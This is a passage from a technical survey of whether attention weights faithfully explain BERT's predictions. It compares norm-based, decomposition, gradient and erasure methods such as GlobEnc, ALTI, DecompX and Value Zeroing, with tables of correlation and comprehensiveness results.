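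Kobayashi and colleagues ran the pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. This variation was far from random for the special tokens, so it corrects their attention weights more than its size suggests. Across heads and texts, the Spearman correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT gives [SEP] large weights mostly where its vector is short, so the weight and the length largely cancel.

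Researchers dispute whether heads that attend to [SEP] collect context there or are in effect switched off, and gradient norms can't settle the question. The short vectors suggest that most of these heads are switched off, but this is a trend across heads, and a few may still collect context.

Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. The Spearman correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. If a prediction depends mainly on informative words such as "dull", raw attention weights don't reflect a distinction that BERT makes through the value vectors.

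### Residual connections and layer normalization

Rollout assumes that the residual connection contributes half of the attention block's output, and the next correction measures the share instead. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* splits the output vector into one part from the token's own position and another from all other positions, then divides the length of the second part by the sum of both lengths. In BERT-base, the measured share from other positions averaged 19%, with single cases ranging from 1% to 61%. Attention weights alone would put that share at 97%, and rollout's assumption would put it at 49%.

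The share given to the residual connection can change which word ranks first. In the two-layer example, raising that share from 50% to 80% lowers the score of "not" from .22 to .07 and the score of "good" from .215 to .12, which puts "good" ahead of "not". Leaving the residual connection out gives "not" .58 and "good" .16. The attention weights are the same in all three cases.

Splitting the output in this way requires a rule for layer normalization, which works on the whole vector at once. Let $z_{ij}$ be the part of the vector at position $i$ that comes from position $j$, and $z_i$ the sum of these parts. Each part then becomes

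$$g(z_{ij}) = \frac{z_{ij} - m(z_{ij})}{s(z_i)} \odot \gamma$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's numbers, $s$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ the learned scale for each number. Every part uses the standard deviation of the whole vector, so the parts still add up to the true output, apart from a constant.

Modarressi and colleagues extend this to almost the whole layer in GlobEnc. They apply the rule after the attention block, then add the second residual connection and apply the rule again for the second layer normalization. They leave out the feed-forward block because its nonlinear function doesn't split into parts, although its output still affects the standard deviation in the second normalization. The lengths of the parts form a matrix for each layer, and GlobEnc multiplies these matrices across layers as rollout does.

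### What each correction adds

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. They correlated the last layer's [CLS] row with their gradient-times-input scores for the true class. The numbers in the table are mean Spearman correlations, and every method listed uses rollout to combine layers.

| Score within each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
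|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual share fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc, with both layer normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

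The second row shows rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. Its correlation of −0.24 on SST-2 is even lower than the 0.13 they found for DistilBERT, but they used a different model and a different gradient score.

On SST-2, the two main corrections have almost independent effects. Replacing weights with vector lengths raises the correlation by about 0.55, whether or not the score includes a realistic residual connection. Including the residual connection raises it by about 0.30 with either weights or lengths. Sampling error can't explain gains of this size, and the pattern recurs in other models. On SST-2, GlobEnc reached 0.83 with BERT-large, compared with −0.38 for averaged weights, and 0.64 with ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining task.

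Surprisingly, the correlation falls from 0.73 to −0.21 when the calculation includes the first layer normalization. Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to the learned scales $\gamma$. In both of a layer's normalizations, a few of the 768 scales are extreme, and those in the first tend to be the opposite of those in the second. They suspect that the second normalization partly undoes the first's effect on those few dimensions.

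A two-dimensional example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose "good" contributes (3, 0.5) and "the" contributes (0.5, 2), so their lengths are 3.0 and 2.1. A first normalization that multiplies the second number by 5 turns them into (3, 2.5) and (0.5, 10), with lengths of 3.9 and 10.0, so "the" now appears to matter more. A second normalization that divides the same number by 5 restores the original order. Someone who measures lengths between the two normalizations therefore sees a ranking that the layer reverses before passing its vectors on.

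The drop doesn't come from multiplying layers together, because the same score also agreed much less with gradients inside single layers. Restoring more of the computation therefore doesn't always raise agreement, and a score that stops halfway through a layer can do worse than a cruder one. GlobEnc omits the feed-forward block and the classifier, and adding either might not raise its high correlation further.

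When Modarressi and colleagues stopped the rollout at earlier layers, the correlation curves flattened after the first few layers. On SST-2, GlobEnc's correlation was 0.74 by layer 6 and 0.77 by layer 12. They infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and makes only minor adjustments afterwards. Repeated averaging could also produce such a curve. As rollout multiplies more matrices, the rows for different positions become more alike, so averaging them again changes little whatever the new layer does. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence about when BERT identifies these tokens. The multiplication clearly matters, since GlobEnc's single-layer correlations never exceeded 0.41 without it.

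### The direction of the vectors

A vector's length doesn't show whether it adds to the output or works against it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give two reasons to distrust lengths in BERT: the vectors that add up to an output point in many different directions, particularly in the early layers, and a few extreme numbers in a vector can dominate its length, because calculating the length squares each number.

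Their method, ALTI, measures how close each part comes to the whole. With $y_i$ as the output of the attention block at position $i$ and $t_{ij}$ as the part from position $j$, it computes

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik} \rVert_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences, which gives extreme numbers less influence than squaring does. A part gets a score of zero if it is further from the output than a vector of zeros is. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does.

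Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use a projection instead. If a head's output is $o_i$ and $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$ is the transformed value vector, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij} \tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector, and its alignment with the output. Contribution weights sum to 1 over the positions, but an individual weight can be negative or greater than 1.

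Suppose three weighted vectors, (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, 0), add up to (3, 2). The methods divide the credit as follows:

| Vector | Share of total length | ALTI | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | .55 | .60 | 1.08 |
| (1, 1) | .19 | .40 | .38 |
| (−2, 0) | .27 | 0 | −.46 |

Measured by length, the third vector matters more than the second, even though it opposes the output. ALTI treats it as contributing nothing. Measured by contribution weight, it removes almost half as much as the final output contains. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticize distance measures because such measures don't distinguish a vector that opposes the output from one that does nothing.

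Ferrando and colleagues judged ALTI by erasure tests rather than by agreement with gradients. One of these, comprehensiveness, removes up to half of the highest-scoring tokens in several steps and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted class, so a higher number is better. Their BERT results cover three review datasets and a task where the model predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural:

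| Method | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | Long film reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also did best or tied for best when the test kept only the highest-scoring tokens. Its rankings varied less than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

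ALTI stops after the first layer normalization, where the length-based score had collapsed in GlobEnc's ablation. Adding the second normalization made a negligible difference to ALTI. Measuring closeness to the output therefore seems to avoid the problem that GlobEnc solved by continuing to the end of the layer. Ferrando and colleagues found that the length-based score had a comprehensiveness of 0.134 on SST-2, against 0.174 for GlobEnc. Modarressi and colleagues had found that the same two scores had correlations with gradients of −0.21 and 0.77, respectively. The models were not identical, but a difference of almost 1 in correlation went with a fairly small difference in comprehensiveness.

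Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama and Mistral. In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Contribution weights identified both the important and the dispensable tokens better than raw attention or vector lengths did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but made only 14% of the contribution, a pattern similar to that of [SEP] in BERT. For the other tokens, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights, and adding alignment raised this to 83%.

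These results are less relevant to BERT than ALTI's. Cunningham and Muça Cirone consider their measure applicable to models like BERT in principle, but they did not test it on any such model or compare it with ALTI or gradients. Their test also removes value vectors inside the layers, and contribution weights describe those same vectors, so doing well on it doesn't show which input words a prediction depends on.

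### Whether the agreement supports attention

GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 with gradients is a solid measurement, but it's less clear whether it supports GlobEnc as an explanation, because Modarressi and colleagues used gradients as the standard for comparing the variants. If someone tries several scores and prefers the one that best matches gradients, the match isn't independent evidence that the score is faithful. Every part that Modarressi and colleagues added does exist in BERT, and the same version came out best on three datasets and three models. This rules out a lucky choice, but it doesn't show that gradients are the right standard.

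Some of the agreement also follows from algebra. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of a head's output with respect to the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ is $a_{ij} W_V$. Multiplying it by the vector itself gives

$$a_{ij} W_V e_j = a_{ij} v_j$$

if one ignores the bias. This is the weighted value vector whose length norm-based analysis measures, up to the matrix $W_O$. Residual connections are linear too, and so is layer normalization once its standard deviation is fixed. GlobEnc and gradient times input are therefore related calculations. They differ mainly in that GlobEnc ignores how attention weights respond to the input, omits the feed-forward block and the classifier, and reduces vectors to lengths after every layer.

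*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) removes two of these differences. It passes the parts themselves through all the layers instead of reducing them to lengths, and it includes the feed-forward blocks and the classifier. To split a nonlinear function, it replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point on the curve for the actual input. Each token then has a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores sum to the model's output for that class. The decomposition treats the whole network as linear for the given input, so, leaving biases aside, a token's score is exactly gradient times input in a copy of BERT whose attention weights, normalization scales and slopes are fixed. Ali and colleagues arrived at nearly the same calculation by starting from gradients and correcting them.

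So the more completely one corrects attention, the closer it comes to being a gradient method. That is a good reason to use the corrected scores, but a poor defence of attention heatmaps, which usually show the raw weights. Those had a correlation of −0.11 on SST-2 even after rollout. It is also unclear how much the attention weights contribute to GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77, because the ablation lacks a version with uniform attention weights and the real value vectors, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the vectors alone.

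One argument for corrected attention is that it is much faster to compute than gradients for studying how information moves between positions inside BERT. Modarressi and colleagues computed it in seconds, while their gradient maps, which covered the effect of every position on every other in each layer, took hours. This advantage mostly disappears for explaining a prediction, because finding which words mattered takes only one backward pass, as Bastings and Filippova stress.

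The erasure results are a better reply, since nobody obtained them by matching gradients. ALTI's lead over gradient methods depends on the task, though. The DecompX paper repeats the comparison on BERT with a different erasure test, which replaces the highest-scoring tokens with [MASK] and averages the fall in the predicted class's probability:

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
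| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.401 | 0.498 | 0.342 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.433 | 0.544 | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.445 | 0.579 | 0.381 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.469 | 0.515 | 0.355 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.612 | 0.703 | 0.453 |

ALTI outperforms integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain, which have one text per example. It does worse on MNLI and on QNLI, where the model has to relate a question to a sentence. DecompX does best on all four datasets, but much of its advantage on SST-2 comes from the classifier, which attention weights don't describe. Without the classifier, its SST-2 score falls from 0.627 to 0.288, slightly below GlobEnc's.

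GlobEnc does less well on tests of grammar. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", where one other word determines whether "themselves" or "herself" is correct. They correlated each method's scores with those from blank-out. In the fine-tuned model, the Spearman correlation was −0.09 for GlobEnc, 0.19 for ALTI and 0.31 for their own method, Value Zeroing. Value Zeroing sets one position's value vectors to zero in a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much each output vector changes.

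The DecompX paper objects that blanking out single words misses how words work together. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged, so both seem unimportant. This criticism is fair for film reviews but weaker for the grammar sentences, because Mohebbi and colleagues chose tasks where a single word determines the answer. GlobEnc's high correlation with gradients on three classification tasks therefore does not guarantee that its scores will predict the effect of removing a word in another task.

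Agreement with gradients is also a strange goal for corrected attention, because ALTI can outperform gradient times input. On long film reviews, ALTI had a comprehensiveness of 0.308, compared with 0.197 for gradient times input. If the two methods agreed perfectly, they would rank the words in the same order, and ALTI would lose its advantage.

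## The view that agreement with gradients is the wrong test

Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other attribution methods, because those methods don't agree with one another either.

### How well the yardsticks agree

Neely and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT and trained a BiLSTM on five datasets. SST-2 and a set of long film reviews have one text per example, while MNLI, SNLI and a set of Quora question pairs have two. They trained each model with three random seeds, drew 500 test examples per seed, and computed the mean Kendall correlation between every pair of explanations. The attention score was the [CLS] row of attention rollout for DistilBERT and the raw attention weights for the BiLSTM.

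They compared attention with integrated gradients and four other methods. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between each unit's activation and its activation for a reference input. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. The other two are versions of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over every order in which one could add the words. These are the results for DistilBERT, leaving out SHAP:

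| Pair of methods | SST-2 | Long film reviews | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Rollout and DeepLIFT | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Rollout and LIME | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
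| DeepLIFT and LIME | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Averaged over the datasets, rollout's correlation with the other three methods is low, at 0.17, but those three correlate with one another even less, at 0.12 (last three rows). Integrated gradients also correlates less with DeepLIFT than attention does on all five datasets. A low score for attention therefore means little here, since the established methods would fail the same test.

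Across sentences in SST-2, the correlation between rollout and integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 0.17, close to the 0.16 or so expected from unrelated rankings of 20 tokens.

The disagreement between the two reference rankings limits how high attention can score, but it didn't force the score as low as it was. If two rankings put a pair of tokens in opposite orders, any third ranking must contradict one of them. So if two rankings without ties have a Kendall correlation of $\tau$, a third ranking's average correlation with them is at most $(1+\tau)/2$. On SST-2, $\tau$ was 0.05, which gives a limit of about 0.52, and rollout's average was 0.09. The disagreement does mean that at least one reference ranking must be badly wrong by the standard of the other, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

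The argument is much weaker for the BiLSTM. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed at 0.87 on SST-2 and 0.73 on long film reviews. LIME, which doesn't use gradients, agreed with integrated gradients at 0.50 on SST-2 and 0.65 on the reviews. Raw attention agreed with these three methods at only 0.11 to 0.25, so attention is the outlier there. This supports the correlation argument that Jain and Wallace made about recurrent networks, at least for single texts. But on SNLI, attention agreed with DeepLIFT at 0.32, more than integrated gradients did (0.25).

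Rank correlation can also be low when methods agree in a way a reader would notice. Neely and colleagues show heatmaps for an SST-2 sentence in which almost every method highlights "technically", yet the average Kendall correlation between the methods is 0.01. Most of the methods agree on the important word but order the rest differently. Neely and colleagues report similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations, so the low averages are not specific to Kendall's coefficient.

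### Whether several rankings can be right

Neely and colleagues also question whether there is one ideal ranking for attention to match. A ranking of tokens captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, and they suggest that many plausible rankings may exist. For example, if two words together indicate that a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

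An obvious reply is that a trained model computes a given prediction in one way, so a method that describes something else is wrong, however plausible it looks. People may be unsure how to rank the words, but that doesn't make the model's computation ambiguous.

The reply is right about the computation, but one computation can still support several rankings of word importance. Suppose a model adds 2 points to the score for "negative" if a review contains "dull", and 3 points if it contains both "not" and "good". In a review with all three words, removing "dull" lowers the score by 2 points, while removing either "not" or "good" lowers it by 3, so "dull" matters least. Shapley values split the 3 points equally between "not" and "good", giving 1.5 to each and 2 to "dull", so "dull" matters most. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but the first measures the effect of removing a word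 and the second measures each word's share of the score. A researcher has to choose which of these to measure before a low correlation between methods can count against either method.

This can't explain all of the disagreement in DistilBERT, because some of the methods estimate the same quantity. Both versions of SHAP estimate Shapley values, one using integrated gradients and the other using DeepLIFT. Their correlation was between 0.04 and 0.18 in DistilBERT, whereas in the BiLSTM it was 0.81 on SST-2 and 0.70 on long film reviews. At least one of them must therefore be a poor approximation in DistilBERT.

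Neely and colleagues recommend trying several explanation methods and having people check which explanations fit their intuition for the use at hand, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. This is a weak substitute for the correlation test if the aim is faithfulness, because people can only judge whether an explanation is plausible.

### Disagreement in a model with one layer

Attention and gradients can differ even in a model that Lopardo and colleagues can analyse completely, with one attention layer and no information mixing before it. Their formula for the gradient has a value term and a softmax term. The first comes from the token's effect on its own value vector, and the second from its effect on the attention weights. For one head without biases, taking the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding $x_j$ gives

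$$x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f = \underbrace{a_j\, w \cdot v_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{a_j\, s_j\, w \cdot (v_j - o)}_{\text{softmax term}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight from [CLS] to token $j$, $s_j$ is the score that the softmax turns into that weight, $v_j$ is the token's value vector, $o$ is the head's output, and $w$ are the classifier's weights. The value term is what the token adds to the prediction. The softmax term depends on whether more attention to the token would raise or lower the prediction.

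Suppose the head gives three words attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their values contribute 0.2, 1.5 and −1 to the score for "positive" before weighting. The prediction is then 0.41. The last column shows how much the prediction falls when a word is deleted and the softmax redistributes its attention among the others.

| Word | Attention | Value term | Gradient times input | Effect of deletion |
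|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | .67 | .13 | −.15 | −.42 |
| superb | .24 | .37 | .63 | .35 |
| slow | .09 | −.09 | −.09 | −.14 |

"Film" adds a little to the prediction, but its gradient times input is negative because its value is below the average. Deleting it raises the prediction to 0.83, since most of the attention it received shifts to "superb". The words ranked by the size of deletion's effect are "film", "superb", "slow", which is also their order by attention weight. Gradient times input puts "superb" first, so a test that used it as the standard would score attention lower for a ranking that matches the effects of deletion.

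With different numbers, gradients would do better than attention, and attention can't show that "film" counts against the label whatever the numbers are. The example shows only that we can't tell from disagreement alone which score is wrong.

Multiple heads add another source of disagreement, because the gradient weights each head by its effect on the prediction before averaging. Suppose one head gives two words weights of .8 and .2, and another gives them .2 and .8. Each word's average attention is .5. If the words' values count ten times as much in the first head (1 versus .1), the value terms are .41 and .14.

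Lopardo and colleagues also derive what LIME computes in this model. For long texts of distinct words, its score for a word approaches

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_j\, w \cdot v_j - a'_j\, w \cdot v'_j\right)$$

where $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ are the weight and value vector for the "unknown" token that LIME puts in the word's place. LIME and gradient times input therefore share the value term. LIME subtracts what the replacement would have contributed, and gradient times input adds the softmax term.

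They tried one deeper model, a classifier with six layers of six heads. For one negative review, LIME's scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.42 with the average attention in the first layer. Taking the absolute values of the LIME scores raised the correlation to 0.67, so much of the apparent disagreement came from comparing signed scores with attention weights, which are never negative. This result comes from a single review, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

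### Deleting words from BERT's input

If gradients are an uncertain standard, one can instead compare both scores with how the model responds to changes in its input. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on four sentiment datasets: short film reviews, tweets, long film reviews and restaurant reviews. They then deleted words from correctly classified texts in descending order of score and recorded how quickly accuracy fell.

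Accuracy fell at similar rates for the gradient norm, gradient times input and relevance propagation. For attention, it fell about as fast as with random word deletion.

They computed their attention score by starting with a relevance of 1 at the output and passing it back through every layer in proportion to the attention weights, ignoring all other connections. This is close to attention rollout without the residual connections, which carry most of each vector in BERT. The result is therefore strong evidence against tracing attention through the layers in this way, but it doesn't show how well raw attention from the [CLS] row of a single layer would do.

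The same paper shows that scores can be consistent and still do poorly on such a test. Wu and Ong fine-tuned each model again from a different random initialization and correlated the two sets of scores. The Pearson correlations were 0.73 to 0.85 for attention, only somewhat lower than the 0.81 to 0.91 for the gradient norm. Yet deleting words in order of their attention scores was hardly better than chance. The five highest-scoring words for the tweets included "in" and "to" under attention, while "weird", "sad", "nice", "sweet" and "excellent" scored highest under the gradient norm.

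### Sentences with a known answer

Another approach is to choose a task where grammar determines which word the model needs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses 4,276 sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines whether the verb is "do" or "does". Half the sentences were for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after it, so it presumably used the word that determines the verb.

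At each layer, the first test measured how highly each method ranked that word among the words contributing to the [MASK] position. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors improved the result considerably, and Value Zeroing did best across the layers. Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it shows how much a word contributes to a layer's output given where the layer's heads attend.

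The second test correlated each method's scores with the effect of blanking out input words. For attention rollout, the Spearman correlation was −0.10 in the pretrained model and −0.07 in the fine-tuned one, while random scores gave −0.01 and 0.00. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation of any method, a modest 0.31.

In one example sentence, the probability of the correct verb fell by 0.99 without the subject "pictures". The attention-based scores favoured [CLS], and the gradient methods favoured "hat", a nearby singular noun. Both missed the subject, so a high correlation between them wouldn't have shown that attention had identified the right word.

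The paper also criticizes gradients for a result that may not be a fault. Classifiers trained to read singular or plural from the [MASK] position at each layer performed better with depth. The gradient scores for the decisive word fell with depth, so gradient times input had a correlation of −0.99 with the classifiers' performance in the fine-tuned model. The paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers. But once the [MASK] position encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the prediction no longer needs the vector at the subject's position, so the gradient with respect to that vector should be small.

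Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used a similar task with 29,000 natural sentences. They applied each method to the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb, and checked whether it ranked the verb's subject highly. They counted only sentences where the model chose the correct form. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two top-ranked tokens, and the average of 1 divided by its rank.

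| Method | BERT-base, top two | BERT-base, 1/rank | BERT-large, top two | BERT-large, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Relevance propagation, constant attention | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Relevance propagation through attention | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

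The gap between the first two rows is a serious problem for using agreement with "gradients" as a test. Both scores come from the same gradient, but in BERT-base the gradient norm ranks the subject in the top two 78% of the time, while gradient times input does so only 29% of the time. A method that agreed perfectly with one score would have to disagree with the other.

Arras and colleagues did not test raw attention or rollout, citing earlier studies in which such methods did worse than relevance propagation. Their results therefore help in choosing a standard for judging attention, but do not measure how well attention itself performs. The choice may not carry over to other models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradient norm put the subject in the top two only 28% of the time, barely above the 24% for random scores.

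Such a test depends on having the right answers. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as the verb's subject, which is often wrong in sentences with several clauses. Correcting this raised the average 1/rank of one method in GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81. Even when the subject is labeled correctly, a model might infer the verb's number from another word, such as "these" before a noun. A method that highlighted "these" would then be faithful but lose points. The test is most useful for detecting methods that do no better than chance when the model clearly relies on grammar.

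### Words that experts marked

Most tasks have no grammatical rule that determines the right answer, so researchers use human annotations instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026). They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but a different pretraining procedure, to detect biased sentences in US news. Trained annotators had marked the words that made a sentence biased, on average 1.7 out of 31 tokens. The researchers measured the probability that a marked token has a higher score than an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

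| Score | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer, [CLS] row | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Attention rollout | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Raw attention in BERT-base is about as good as guessing. Its result of 0.52 is within sampling error of 0.5, given a standard deviation of 0.22 and a test set of roughly 200 biased sentences. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight helps in all four models, presumably because it discounts large weights that don't affect the prediction.

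These numbers measure plausibility. If BERT detected biased sentences from words that no annotator marked, raw attention could be faithful and still score 0.5. Chen and colleagues therefore separately tested what the model uses. They masked the words that annotators had marked, restored the original outputs of selected attention heads, and measured how much of the difference between biased and unbiased sentences returned. Models whose scores matched the annotators' choices better did not consistently recover more of that difference.

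This second test concerns the outputs of heads, so it does not evaluate attention weights as scores for words. It can identify heads that matter to the prediction, which would be a sensible step before interpreting their weights.

They also tried training BERT to attend to the words that the annotators had marked. In BERT-base, this lowered raw attention's plausibility score on the test set from 0.52 to 0.48, and the F1 score for detecting bias from 0.829 to 0.805.

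### Gradients that pass through the softmax

Relevance propagation can help test whether gradient-like methods go wrong at the softmax in BERT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of it. One passes relevance back through both the value vectors and the attention weights, including the softmax. The other, from Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the value vectors.

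They used BERT-base models fine-tuned on SST-2 and on long film reviews. Their standard was leave-one-out: they hid one token at a time and measured the change in the score for the predicted class. These are the mean Pearson correlations with leave-one-out when the weights are constant in different layers:

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST-2 | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
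| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST-2, treating the weights as constants in the last six layers accounts for the whole improvement, and adding the first six changes little. Layer 10 has the largest effect of any single layer, raising the correlation to 0.32. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and late layers.

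The long film reviews support this much less. The best result there comes from constant weights in the early and middle layers, and using them only in the last three layers lowers the correlation. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts depend more on one another, which may limit how well any such method can predict the effect of removing one word.

They give two reasons why the softmax step might mislead. When all the scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal weights, so relevance spreads to tokens that contributed nothing. The step also relies on the slope of the softmax at the current scores, which may not predict the effect of a change as large as removing a word.

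A further weakness of gradient times input is that it changes when the same number is added to every score in the one-layer model, even though the attention weights, the prediction and the effect of every deletion stay the same. This happens because the softmax term in its formula multiplies by the score itself. If the scores in the three-word example were 12, 11 and 10 instead of 2, 1 and 0, gradient times input would change from (−.15, .63, −.09) to (−1.54, 3.30, −1.36). The gradient norm doesn't include this multiplication, which may partly explain why it did so much better in the test by Arras and colleagues.

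These results are relevant to ordinary gradients because relevance propagation is closely related to gradient times input. The version that treats attention weights as constant amounts to gradient times input in a copy of BERT with those weights fixed. Arras and colleagues prove that the other version's rule for the softmax is gradient times input for that step. Part of what a standard gradient adds in BERT's later layers may therefore be error, at least for predicting the effect of deletion on short texts. If so, a weak correlation between attention and such a gradient would partly reflect the gradient's inaccuracy.

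Fixing the attention weights is not always appropriate. The within-head comparison uses gradient norms, so fixing the weights would make the gradient shares equal to the attention weights and the comparison pointless. In the three-word example, including the softmax term brings gradient times input closer to the effect of deletion, raising the Pearson correlation from 0.64 to 0.96. Arras and colleagues also got better results in BERT by passing relevance through the attention weights. One possible reason is that finding a verb's subject depends on where the heads attend, while many sentiment words matter mainly through their own value vectors.

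Attention rollout correlated only weakly with leave-one-out, You and colleagues' standard, at 0.08 and 0.04. Integrated gradients did no better, at −0.05 and 0.00. A study that judged rollout by integrated gradients in these models would therefore have compared two scores that were both nearly unrelated to leave-one-out.

### What erasure tests can decide

Erasure tests also have a weakness, because they measure how the model reacts to inputs unlike any it saw in training. Deleting "film" from "The film was not good." leaves "The was not good.", which people don't write in reviews. A change in the prediction might therefore come from the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of "film". You et al. acknowledge this problem. They hide a token by blocking all attention to it, which leaves a gap in the numbered positions of the text. Replacing the token with [MASK] or an "unknown" marker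 avoids the gap but adds a token that fine-tuning rarely or never included.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* raises another objection to removing input words. Removing a word alters the queries and keys in every later layer, so the heads attend to different positions than they did in the original sentence. An erasure test therefore measures the word's contribution together with the model's adjustment to its absence. This is a fair objection if the aim is to describe how information moved through the original sentence. It matters less for predicting what the model would do without the word, since that prediction should include the adjustment. Value Zeroing has the opposite limitation, because it leaves out any effect a word has by directing attention elsewhere.

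Different erasure tests can also favour different methods, much as different gradient scores do. You et al. ran a second test, which removes tokens in order of importance. The model's score should fall quickly when the most important tokens go first and slowly when the least important go first, so a larger gap between the two curves is better.

| Method | SST-2, leave-one-out correlation | SST-2, gap | Long film reviews, gap |
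|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Relevance propagation, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Relevance propagation through attention | 0.22 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST-2, the two versions of relevance propagation rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Leave-one-out matches itself perfectly but is no better than either version at choosing which tokens to remove together. On the long reviews it does much worse, although the test there removed tokens in blocks of 16. Leave-one-out can underrate redundant words, which may be part of the reason.

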